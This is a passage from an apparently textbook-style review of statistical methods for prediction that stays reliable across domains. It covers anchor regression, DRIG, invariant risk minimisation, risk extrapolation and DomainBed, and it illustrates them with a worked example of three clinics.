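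The large-γ limit may also not be causal when there are fewer independent shifts than predictors. Many rules then have a mean residual that stays the same across domains, and the method gives the most accurate of them. Suppose the two clinics differ only in average admission risk. A shift in X1 passes through to Y and X2 in full, so any rule with a + b = 1 is right on average at both clinics, and the most accurate such rule is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. Anchor regression gives this rule for every value of γ, and the rule still has an error of 3.5 at clinic C.

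This example shows a limit of a check that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose. They prove that if γ = 0 and the large-γ limit give the same coefficients, every value in between does too, and that under further conditions these coefficients are causal effects free of hidden confounding. One condition is that an anchor acts directly on each predictor. The example meets every other condition, but no anchor acts directly on X2, and X2 gets half the weight even though it causes nothing.

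With many domains and few predictors, there may instead be no linear rule that is right on average in every domain. An analyst can test for this in the training data. If no such rule exists, the worst-case error keeps growing with γ, and complete invariance is impossible however much accuracy the analyst gives up.

### Choosing γ

Under the theorem, the choice of γ depends on how far the target might lie from the training domains, compared with their distances from one another. Someone who knows the laboratory equipment at the new clinic may be able to judge this. A second way to choose γ uses a probability instead of the worst case, and needs no causal model. If each new domain's shift is a random draw from the same normal distribution as the training shifts, and nothing else differs, then γ = 2.7 minimises the error level that 90% of new domains stay below, and γ = 3.8 does so for 95%.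 These values are the 90% and 95% quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues do not recommend reading γ off that distribution in practice, because real shifts are rarely normal. They suggest leaving out whole domains, computing the error in each, and choosing the γ that minimises a high quantile of those errors. They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, predicting demand from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with each day as a domain. For the 90% quantile, the best γ was about 2 and reduced the error by 10% compared with ordinary regression. For the 5% quantile, which represents the easiest days, the best γ was about 0.35. They chose γ and measured the improvement on the same held-out days, so 10% may be slightly optimistic. They also had two years of days, whereas six hospitals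 would give only six errors, too few to estimate a 90% quantile.

### When the means do not differ

Every variable in the original clinics has a mean of zero, so the mean residual of any linear rule is zero at both A and B. The penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression returns the pooled rule for every γ, with its error of 3.22 at clinic C. The clinics differ in their variances and slopes, which do not affect the penalty.

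Preprocessing can create this blind spot. Rothenhäusler and colleagues analysed gene activity in 13 human tissues but could not use tissue as the anchor, because the published data had already been normalised within each tissue, which removed the differences in means between tissues. They used other recorded variables instead, such as sex and genotyping platform. A hospital analyst who standardises each site's measurements separately before pooling them would likewise remove the differences in means between sites.

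### Penalising differences in error

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, replace the mean residual with the whole squared error. Their method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), minimises

R₀ + γ × weighted average of (R_d − R₀),

where R_d is the rule's mean squared error in domain d and R₀ is the smallest of these errors. At γ = 0 it fits the easiest domain alone, and at γ = 1, with domains weighted by size, it is again ordinary regression on the pooled data.

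Suppose the test has no offset, but its noise n has variance 1 at one clinic and 3 at the other. All means are equal, so anchor regression reduces to ordinary least squares. DRIG with equal weights minimizes (1 − b)² + b² + γb², which gives the test a weight of 1/(2 + γ). Both the objective and the weight are the same as for anchor regression with the offsets. The errors in the table, 2.33, 0.94 and 1, are also the same, but now apply to a new clinic where the noise has variance 17.

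The guarantee has the same form as before, but now also covers changes in variance. Shen and colleagues assume a linear system with the same coefficients in every domain and a reference domain whose noise is no larger than that of any other, in the sense of the matrix inequality above. DRIG then minimises the worst-case error over all targets whose noise exceeds the reference level by at most γ times the average excess in training. When the domains differ only in means and one of them has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. When variances differ as well, DRIG can protect against shifts in many more directions. For example, the differences in means between two hospitals lie along a single line, but the noise at one of them can be larger in every variable at once.

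The condition about the reference domain is easy to overlook. With offsets of +1 and −1, every rule has the same squared error at both clinics, so DRIG has no difference to penalise, even though anchor regression works well there. Measuring every variable from its mean at one chosen clinic fixes this by turning the offsets into 0 and 2.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) requires neither a reference domain nor a linear system. It takes two domains and looks for the rule whose residuals have the same average product with each predictor in both. The objective is the average error plus a penalty that grows with distance from that rule, fastest in the directions where the predictors differ most between the domains. Here γ = 0 gives ordinary regression. The objective again equals a worst-case error, this time over every distribution whose second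 moments (the averages of squares and products) stay within a bound set by the two training domains. The theorem requires only that these averages be finite.

Such weak assumptions buy a guarantee about a particular class of targets and no more. For the limit to be the causal rule, Berarducci and colleagues need the average outcome given its causes to be linear and the same in both domains, and the residuals of the causal rule to have the same average product with every predictor in both. At clinics A and B the second condition fails. The residual of the causal rule is e, and its average product with X2 is c, which is 1 at A and 2 at B. The results for the three pairs of training clinics are:

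| What differs in training | Anchor regression, large γ | DRIG, large γ | Causal regularisation, large γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of X2 (+1 and −1) | X1 | No effect unless measured from one clinic | No effect unless measured from one clinic |
| Noise in X2 (variance 1 and 3) | No effect | X1 | X1 |
| v and c (clinics A and B) | No effect | 0.44 X1 + 0.42 X2 | −0.4 X1 + 0.6 X2 |

In the last row, DRIG settles on a rule with an error of 0.53 at both A and B, but about 3.2 at clinic C, hardly better than the pooled rule. NegDRO fails in the same way. Causal regularisation moves towards a rule with an error of 6.9 at C. Neither result contradicts a theorem, because DRIG assumes that the system's coefficients, including c, do not change, and clinic C lies outside the class that causal regularisation protects, however large γ is. But an analyst who saw only A and B would get no warning from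 either method. Testing whether P(Y given X_S) is the same at both clinics does pick out X1, so the searches of the previous section are the better tool when slopes differ between sites.

### How the extensions did on real data

Shen et al. and Berarducci et al. both used gene activity measurements from human retinal cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Each team predicted one gene's activity from nine others and tested its prediction rules on cells in which a different gene had been suppressed.

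Shen and colleagues trained on 11,485 untreated cells and ten sets of treated ones. DRIG's worst error fell as γ rose and levelled off above about 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ but generally had a larger worst error, which suggests that the suppressions changed variances as well as means. Both did better than minimising the error in the worst training domain. However, they tested on the 50 domains, out of hundreds, where regression on untreated cells had done worst, which favours robust methods.

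Berarducci and colleagues tested both methods on all 417 domains not used for training. With the full training data, ordinary regression beat causal regularisation in about 75% of them, mostly by small margins, while causal regularisation made larger gains in a few. With only 100 cells from each training domain, causal regularisation did better in about 77%. They attribute this to ordinary regression being imprecise in small samples, so the penalty helps even where the shift is mild. Across the two experiments, causal regularisation seems to lose a little accuracy in most domains and gain a lot in a few. Berarducci and colleagues chose γ by the size of the penalty on held-out data, which does not take accuracy into account, so a different value might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

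In the one hospital test, Shen and colleagues used 31 measurements to predict patients' average heart rate two to three days after admission to intensive care. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 from a hospital in Boston. DRIG had a lower error than ordinary regression, but anchor regression did not. The regions did not satisfy the assumption about a reference domain, so the theorem does not explain the result, and a test on 67 patients at one hospital is too small to establish how often it would recur.

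The new hospital's admission measurements are available two days before the heart rates we want to predict. Shen and colleagues use such data to set γ and the domain weights. They match the averages of the predictors' squares and products implied by DRIG to those observed in the target domain. This lets them measure the size of the shift instead of guessing it, but only for the predictors.

### A single dataset

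All these methods need at least two domains or a recorded anchor. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) build artificial domains from one dataset. They assume that the outcome is some function of the predictors plus noise that is independent of that function's value. Under this assumption, the causal rule has the same mean squared error for patients with low predictions as for those with high ones. For any candidate rule, the method compares the error among patients whose predictions lie below a threshold with the overall error, and repeats this for every threshold. The penalty is an average of the squared differences, each scaled by the share of patients below the threshold.

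Yang and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals a worst case over reweightings of the patients by their predicted values, minus a term that penalises extreme reweightings. Reweighting by predictions leaves P(Y given X) unchanged, so the method protects against covariate shift but not against a change in what a test result means. When the predictors and the outcome are jointly normal, ordinary regression has equally large errors at every predicted value, so the penalty is zero and the method returns ordinary regression at any setting. At clinic A it would keep 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. With several domains, Yang and colleagues add their penalty to DRIG, and on the retinal-cell data the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

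*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) reviews a method for reducing bias from hidden confounding in a single dataset when the confounder influences a large share of the predictors. If the confounder affects p predictors about equally, the bias is spread across them and its overall size shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. The method reduces the strongest patterns of joint variation among the predictors, which the confounder tends to produce, and then fits a lasso. Its guarantee applies when there are at least as many predictors as cases, so it suits gene data better than a risk score with twelve inputs.

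### Nonlinear rules

The anchor objective can be computed for any prediction function, since it needs only residuals and domain labels. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use this to define a nonlinear version, and DRIG's objective extends just as easily, but the theorems hold only for linear systems. In a linear system, a shift adds the same amount to every residual in a domain, so the mean residual captures its whole effect. With a nonlinear rule, the same shift can change the error by different amounts for different patients, and √γ no longer measures how large a shift the rule can safely handle. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conjecture that the nonlinear version behaves much like the linear one. Without a proof, γ becomes a setting to tune on held-out domains, as in anchor boosting, a version built from decision trees that researchers have tried on intensive-care records.

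## Learning invariant features from images and other raw data

Every method so far starts from predictors that people have already defined, such as age or a blood test result, and decides how much weight to give each one. Images and text don't come with such predictors. A scan is a grid of pixel values and a doctor's note is a string of words, and the quantity with a stable relationship to the outcome is usually not a single pixel value or word.

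The same problem arises if the records of clinics A and B contain only two mixtures of the original variables, X1 + X2 and X1 − X2. The slope of severity on the first mixture is 0.50 at A and 0.34 at B, and on the second it is −0.50 at A and −0.67 at B. The empty set fails the test of invariance, and so do the two mixtures together, because using both is equivalent to using X1 and X2. No subset passes, even though half the sum of the mixtures is X1, which is stable. A search over subsets can't find X1 because it never combines the recorded columns.

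A single pixel doesn't measure a fixed variable. The same pixel in a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient and rib in another. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a causal graph of pixels makes little sense, because causation operates between the things in a picture and not between its pixels. Words have a similar problem, since "pneumonia" means something different after "no sign of". There are also too many subsets of inputs to test. Even a 14-by-14 image with two colour channels has 392 inputs, and therefore about 10^118 subsets. The analyst instead has to learn a function Φ, called a representation, that computes stable features from the raw input.

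### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this purpose. It looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is optimal in every training domain at once ("classifier" here includes regression rules). Among the pairs that qualify, it picks the one with the smallest total error:

minimise the sum over domains of R_d(w∘Φ),

subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every domain d,

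where R_d is the average loss in domain d. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the best classifier returns the average outcome given Φ(X). The constraint therefore requires the average of Y given Φ(X) = h to be the same in every domain where the value h occurs. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the noise in Y to vary between domains.

Solving this exactly is very hard, because checking one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier separately in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version in three steps:

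1. **Turn the constraint into a penalty.** The obvious penalty is the distance between w and each domain's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Suppose Φ multiplies X2 by a small number k. The best classifier compensates by multiplying its weight on X2 by 1/k, so the distance grows without limit as k shrinks, then drops to zero at k = 0, which is the representation we want. The gradient of R_d with respect to w has no such jump. For a convex loss, it is zero exactly when w is optimal, so its squared length can serve as the penalty.
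2. **Fix the classifier.** Doubling w and halving Φ leaves every prediction unchanged. An algorithm could therefore make the penalty vanish by shrinking Φ and inflating w, without making the predictions any more stable. Holding w constant prevents this.
3. **Reduce the classifier to one number.** For linear classifiers, a single fixed weight of 1 is enough. Φ then outputs the prediction itself.

The resulting objective is

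sum over domains of R_d(Φ) + λ × (dR_d(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)².

For squared error and a prediction f, the derivative is twice the average of f² − fY over a domain. It is zero when multiplying every prediction by the same factor would not reduce the error in that domain.

For the rule 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, f² and fY both average 1.5 at clinic A, so the penalty there is 0. At clinic B they average 10.25 and 7, so the derivative is 2 × (10.25 − 7) = 6.5 and the penalty is its square, 42.25. The rule's predictions are too extreme at B, and multiplying them by 0.68 would reduce the error. For X1 alone, f² and fY both average v, so the penalty is 0 at both clinics.

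However, X1 is not the only rule with zero penalty at both clinics. Setting both derivatives to zero gives four linear rules: 0 for everyone, X1, 0.42 X1 − 0.15 X2, and −0.44 X1 + 0.62 X2. A strict version of IRM would choose the last, because its total error over the two clinics is 1.82, compared with 2 for X1, but its error at clinic C is 7.2. The problem is having too few clinics, not the penalty. Because all the variables are normally distributed, average severity given this rule's prediction equals the prediction at both clinics, so the rule meets the original definition too. Adding clinic D from the section on invariant sets (v = 1 and c = 0.5) leaves only X1 and the rule that predicts 0 for everyone.

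Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear systems requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation. That is 3 domains for the clinics, but about 421 for an image with 392 inputs and ten learned features. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

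### The coloured digits

The best-known experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, except that colour and label disagreed for 20% of images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in the training domains, but is misleading in the test domain.

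A neural network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), meaning ordinary training on the pooled data, correctly classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images. A network trained with IRM correctly classified 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM had removed most of the influence of colour, even though nobody had specified which feature to ignore.

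The comparison was unfair, though. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain and ERM's arbitrarily. When they reran a version with random settings for both, IRM usually still had the lower test loss. But the IRM run with the best training objective did worse in the test domain than predicting 0 for every image. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a spurious correlation, but an analyst without test labels may not be able to find the settings needed.

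### Equal errors instead of equal predictions

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) replaced IRM's penalty with a simpler one. Risk extrapolation (REx) minimises the sum of the errors in the training domains plus β times the variance of those errors. A large β forces the errors to be nearly equal.

The coloured digits show why equal errors can help. A classifier that uses only colour is wrong for 20% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other. Error rates change in a straight line as colour and label disagree more often, so we can extrapolate to the test domain, where they disagree 90% of the time:

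8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

Minimising the worst error over mixtures of the training domains would not protect against this, because the error on any such mixture is at most 20%. But a classifier with the same error R in both training domains also has an error of 8R − 7R = R in the test domain. With the settings from the original experiment, which were chosen with the help of test data, REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain.

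REx and IRM can favour different predictors when some domains are noisier than others. If the noise in severity has variance 1 at one clinic and 4 at another, predicting from X1 gives mean squared errors of 1 and 4. REx penalises this difference, while IRM does not, because the average severity for a given X1 is the same at both clinics. Krueger and colleagues found that REx performed poorly on such simulated data. REx can do better than IRM under covariate shift, where only P(X) changes. A predictor that uses every input is then already invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct. REx still pushes the model to improve in the domains where it does worst, which helps if the model is too simple to fit every domain well. When Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift to the coloured digits, REx did better than IRM in each of three variants.

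Both methods go wrong on clinics A and B:

| Rule | IRM penalty at A | IRM penalty at B | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0 | 42.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.44 X1 + 0.62 X2 (strict IRM) | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 7.2 |
| 0.44 X1 + 0.42 X2 (strict REx) | 0.13 | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 3.2 |

REx gives the same rule as DRIG in the previous section, because both choose the rule with the smallest error that is equal at the two clinics. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors identify the causal coefficients of a linear system if the data include domains in which someone has fixed each predictor at three different values. If a coefficient is wrong, the error is a quadratic function of the fixed value, so it can be equal for at most two of the three values. Twelve predictors would require 36 such domains, and hospitals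 rarely fix a patient's characteristics.

### The gap between the penalty and invariance

In 2020 and 2021, two analyses found more serious problems with IRM. Kamath and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two binary features, shape and colour, with a label of +1 or −1. In one example, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. The best stable rule predicts 0.8 or −0.8 according to shape. The practical penalty instead leads to a rule that also uses colour. It predicts 0.956 when both features indicate +1, and 0.294 when shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1. Reversing both features reverses the sign of the prediction.

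This rule is not invariant. In the first domain, the average labels for those two groups are 0.946 and 0.385, so one prediction is slightly too high and the other too low. IRM's definition requires each prediction to match the average label for its group, but the practical penalty checks only one weighted average per domain, in which the two errors cancel.

Adding more domains of this kind doesn't eliminate the bad rule, because the penalty's condition is a linear equation in the rate at which colour and label disagree. A rule that satisfies it at two rates therefore satisfies it at every rate. Training with the strict penalty still selects the bad rule as long as the average disagreement in the training domains is below about 28%. Where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, Kamath and colleagues report a loss (half the squared error) of 0.38 for the bad rule, 0.28 for ERM and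 0.18 for the stable rule. All three rules classify every image the same way, so their accuracy is identical, but the bad rule's predicted probabilities are worse, which matters a great deal if the model is used as a risk score.

A strict penalty can also fail in small samples. Kamath and colleagues took three domains where IRM works and changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might. After that change, the only rule with zero penalty in all three domains predicted 0 for every image. The analyst therefore has to use a moderate λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

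Even exact invariance doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-case risk. In the simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues described earlier, the safest predictor was an effect of the outcome. Its relationship to the outcome differed slightly between domains, so a method that requires exact invariance would reject it.

### How many domains are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many domains IRM needs. In their model, the observed data are a function of hidden features, some of which have a fixed relationship to the label and others a relationship that changes between domains.

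Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a scan has two unstable features, each with noise of variance 1. At one hospital these features average 2 and 1 times the label, and at another they average 1 and 2 times the label. Their sum, however, averages 3 times the label at both hospitals, with the same variance. One classifier on the sum is therefore optimal at both, which satisfies IRM's constraint. Including the sum also improves IRM's objective, because the sum adds information and so reduces the error. At a third hospital, where the features average −1 and −2 times the label, the sum averages −3 times the label, so it usually has the wrong sign.

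In general, a combination of unstable features must satisfy one equation per domain to look invariant, and it has one adjustable weight per feature with which to do so. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the observed data are a linear function of the hidden features, IRM recovers the best stable predictor only if there are more domains than unstable features. Otherwise, a rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the stable one. An image may contain hundreds of features that vary between hospitals, so six hospitals are far too few.

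When the function is nonlinear, even this threshold disappears. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a misleading predictor by drawing a ball around each training domain's average values of the unstable features, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's cases. The predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls and all the features, as ERM would, everywhere else. With many unstable features, the share of training cases outside the balls is exponentially small, so the predictor has almost no penalty and is nearly indistinguishable from the ideal one. In a new domain far enough from the training domains, almost every case falls outside the balls. If the unstable correlations are also strong enough and reversed there, the predictor is wrong for about 97.5% of cases or more.

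The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective does not rule it out, but not that training a real network would produce it. The same construction applies to REx and several other alternatives. An analyst who uses a flexible network therefore has no guarantee from the objective alone unless the training domains nearly cover the possible targets, in which case ERM should do well too.

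### When stable features are learnable

More recent work has looked for the conditions under which this kind of learning can succeed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear system with d features, in which the outcome depends on k stable directions and the other d − k directions are unstable. They measure the diversity of the domains by a number γ, which is larger when the unstable features differ more between domains. Under their assumptions, the number of cases needed from each domain is proportional to

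k(d − k) / (number of domains × γ²).

Doubling the number of domains halves the requirement, while doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The domains must also differ in every unstable direction, and the condition that guarantees this requires at least d − k + 1 domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold in a different model.

Even with enough data, a fast algorithm may be unable to find the stable features. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two domains, that an exhaustive search can solve from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a problem of finding a few relevant variables among many, which they assume is hard. This assumption resembles others that computer scientists widely believe but does not follow from them, so the result is more tentative than the hardness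 proof of Gu and colleagues. In simulations with 20 features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as exhaustive search.

Some problems are easier, and fast methods can solve them, for example when the stable part involves only a few features or when the unstable features' correlations with the outcome visibly change. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest calculating how much each feature's correlation with the outcome varies across domains. For a neural network, they do this with the features in its last hidden layer. If most correlations hardly vary, they advise collecting data from more varied places before collecting more from similar ones.

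This check can be misleading about individual features. Between clinics A and B, the correlation of X1 with severity rises from 0.71 to 0.89, while that of X2 rises from 0.82 to 0.98. The correlation changes more for X1, the stable predictor, than for X2, the unstable one, because a correlation also depends on how widely the predictor varies among patients. Zhou and colleagues' theory assumes that the stable features have the same distribution in every domain, which is not true of these clinics.

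In their experiments on coloured digits, greater diversity helped ERM about as much as IRM. As diversity rose from zero to its highest level, IRM's accuracy in the worst-served group of images rose from 61% to 84%, and ERM's from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead was therefore 7 points at the start and 8 at the end. According to the theory, IRM cannot identify the stable features when diversity is zero, so its lead there must have some other cause.

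### When the causal structure is unknown

IRM and REx also assume that P(Y given Φ(X)) is the right thing to hold fixed. As Veitch and colleagues showed, the appropriate condition depends on the causal direction, which an analyst may not know. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn it from the data. They consider three conditions:

- If the outcome causes the inputs, Φ(X) should be independent of the domain among cases with the same outcome.
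- If the inputs cause the outcome and a hidden confounder affects the inputs, the outcome should be independent of the domain among cases with the same Φ(X).
- If a hidden confounder affects the outcome and, by another route, some of the inputs, Φ(X) should be independent of the domain overall.

SaCRL measures how far the current representation violates each of three conditions and adds a penalty that depends mostly on the smallest violation. Early in training, the penalty gives some weight to all three conditions, then gradually concentrates on one. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information.

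In simulations with 5,000 cases, SaCRL identified the correct structure at least 95% of the time. On data simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. The results on coloured digits are less convincing. SaCRL had the highest test accuracy of the methods Behnam and Wang compared, but at 45.2% it was below the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had used test accuracy to choose the weight of the penalty. They also report that it correctly identified the label as the cause in 92% of runs. But shapes and labels have the same distribution in every domain of this experiment, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three conditions, and the experiment can't show that choosing the right condition matters.

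Real images may not fit any of the three structures that SaCRL chooses between. Behnam and Wang applied it to photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, leaving out one style at a time. Their test rejected all three conditions every time, so the structure SaCRL selected was only the closest of the three, and it differed depending on which style they left out.

### Finding stable features after training

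A hospital may already have a trained model and want to know which of its inputs are likely to cause trouble elsewhere. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a check that requires no retraining. It works on named inputs or extracted features, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one domain as the reference.
2. In each of the other domains, replace a feature's values with random draws from the reference domain, and record the average size of the change in the model's predictions.
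3. Divide the variance of these average changes across domains by their squared mean. Vlontzos and colleagues call the result the normalised sensitivity ratio.

If a feature has the same distribution in every domain, the replacement has the same effect in each and the ratio is zero. Suppose three clinics all have v = 1 and c = 1, but add 0, 1 and 3 to their readings of X2, and the first clinic is the reference. Replacing X1 changes a linear model's predictions by an average of 1.13 times the weight on X1 at each of the other two clinics. Replacing X2 changes them by an average of 2.1 times its weight at the second clinic and 3.3 times at the third. The ratio is 0 for X1 and about 0.09 for X2, for any nonzero weights.

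This check needs at least three domains. With two, one is the reference, so each feature has only one average change. The variance of a single number is zero, so every feature would get a ratio of zero and appear stable. The check can also fail with three domains if the other two are equally far from the reference. For example, if the clinics have offsets of 1, −1 and 0 and the last is the reference, replacing X2 has the same average effect at the first two. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying each domain as the reference and keeping the largest ratio. Small shifts are also hard to detect, because halving a small shift divides the ratio by about 16.

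More fundamentally, the calculation never uses the outcome. For a linear model, the ratio depends only on how each feature's own distribution differs between domains. It cannot detect that the test works in opposite directions at clinics A and C, because X2 has the same distribution at both. It also flags a stable predictor such as X1 if one clinic has a wider range of patients than another. Vlontzos and colleagues say the method is meant for cases where only the spurious features shift, as when hospitals calibrate their equipment differently. On bicycle-rental data divided by time of year, it recovered six of the eight features they counted as causal. Temperature differed by 6 to 9 degrees between those periods, so its ratio would be high in any model that used it, whether or not warm weather makes people cycle.

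## Choosing and testing a model on domains it has not seen

Almost every method so far has a setting the analyst must choose, such as γ in anchor regression or the penalty weight λ in IRM. The choice can matter more than the method, as IRM's results on the coloured digits showed. An analyst without labels from the target domain needs another way to choose settings, and then needs to estimate the error at a new site without the estimate being biased by that choice.

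### A procedure for six hospitals

Suppose a hospital group has labelled records from six hospitals and wants to use a model at a seventh.

1. Set one hospital aside before doing anything else. Nobody uses its data until the last step, not even to select predictors or standardise measurements.
2. For each candidate setting, fit the model to four of the other five hospitals and measure its error at the fifth. Repeat until each of the five has had its turn.
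3. Choose the setting with the best results and refit the model to all five hospitals.
4. Do the same for ERM, with the same predictors and as many candidate settings.
5. Test both models once at the hospital set aside. Report the error at every hospital, and the worst as well as the average.

A random split of the pooled records would be easier, but it puts patients from every hospital in both halves, so it measures how well the model predicts for new patients at hospitals in its training data.

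Testing on one held-out hospital gives only one result. The analyst can get six results by running the whole procedure six times, each time setting aside a different hospital for the final test. These results are no longer unbiased once someone uses them to redesign the method. If the method compares domains, the procedure needs at least four domains: one for the final test, one for validation and two to compare.

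### Why accuracy in the training domains misleads

An unstable predictor gets a large weight because it is informative in the training domains. It is just as informative for other patients from those domains, so testing on them can't expose the problem. The three clinics show how much the choice of test matters. Clinics A and B supply the training data, except in the fourth row, where C does too:

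| Test | Error using X1 alone | Error using both predictors |
|---|---|---|
| New patients from A and B | 1 | 0.42 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, average | 1 | 0.97 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, worse clinic | 1 | 1.25 |
| Leave-one-domain-out with C added, average | 1 | 1.70 |
| The actual target, clinic C | 1 | 3.22 |

Testing on new patients from A and B makes the unstable rule look more than twice as good as the stable one. Leaving out one clinic at a time removes nearly all of this advantage, but the average result still slightly favours the unstable rule. Judging each rule by the worse of its two results favours the stable one. If clinic C is among the training clinics, the average also favours the stable rule, because the relationship changes direction in one of the tests. Leave-one-domain-out validation can only penalise a rule for kinds of change that occur between the training domains.

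### Hospitals count for more than patients

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% and varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Testing it on 1,000 patients at each of six hospitals estimates the average with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Increasing the number of patients to 100,000 per hospital only reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, while testing on 1,000 patients at each of 24 hospitals reduces it to 0.7 points.

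The worst result is harder to estimate. If the seventh hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the other six, it has a one-in-seven chance of being worse than all of them. Reducing that chance to 5% would require results from 19 hospitals before the new one. Comparisons between methods are also uncertain with so few hospitals. A new method no better than ERM would still beat it at five or more of six hospitals about 11% of the time.

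In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues call leaving out one domain at a time a compromise researchers make because they have few domains, and offer a large image benchmark with more. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) characterises the number of domains needed in theory by the domain shattering dimension, which depends on both the class of predictors and the range of possible domains.

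### Selecting by conditional independence

Another way to choose between models is to check whether their features have the independences that causal features should have. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) train a network to produce two sets of features, one for the causes of the outcome and one for its effects. If the network has separated them correctly, two things should hold:

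- The outcome is independent of the domain once the causal features are known.
- The two sets of features are independent of each other among cases from the same domain with the same outcome.

At clinics A and B, X1 and X2 pass both checks. If the first set instead contained the pooled rule 0.31 X1 + 0.38 X2, it would fail the second check, because the rule and X2 both contain the noise in the test.

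Salaudeen and Koyejo report that selecting models with these measures of independence gave better models than standard validation did. The measures also don't require the analyst to set aside a training domain. But a model that predicts the same value for everyone passes the first check, so Salaudeen and Koyejo also require the two sets of features together to predict the outcome as well as the full input does.

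Their proof assumes that every domain, including the target, follows the same causal graph, in which no hidden confounder links the causes to the outcome. As with leave-one-domain-out validation, passing the checks provides no evidence about kinds of change that the training data don't contain.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, using different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing them fairly. The first version covered ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings of each method, and chose among them in three ways. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

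The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains, in per cent:

| How they chose settings | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Labels from the hidden domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

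No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however they chose settings. Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the earlier best. They suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning explain most of this improvement, and say the other methods might also improve with further work. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study, also concludes from DomainBed that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent testing.

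IRM's result on the coloured digits depends heavily on how its settings were chosen. Its accuracy came within five points of the 75% ceiling that the random label errors impose when the settings were chosen using labels from the hidden domain, but it did about as badly as ERM when they were chosen without those labels.

In DomainBed, choosing settings by leave-one-domain-out, as in the procedure above, gave worse results than choosing them on new cases from the training domains, but most of the difference comes from the coloured digits. This dataset has only three domains, so after hiding one and leaving out another, each trial network trained on a single domain, and IRM had no second domain to compare it with. Without the coloured digits, leave-one-domain-out lowers ERM's accuracy by 0.8 points instead of 3.2.

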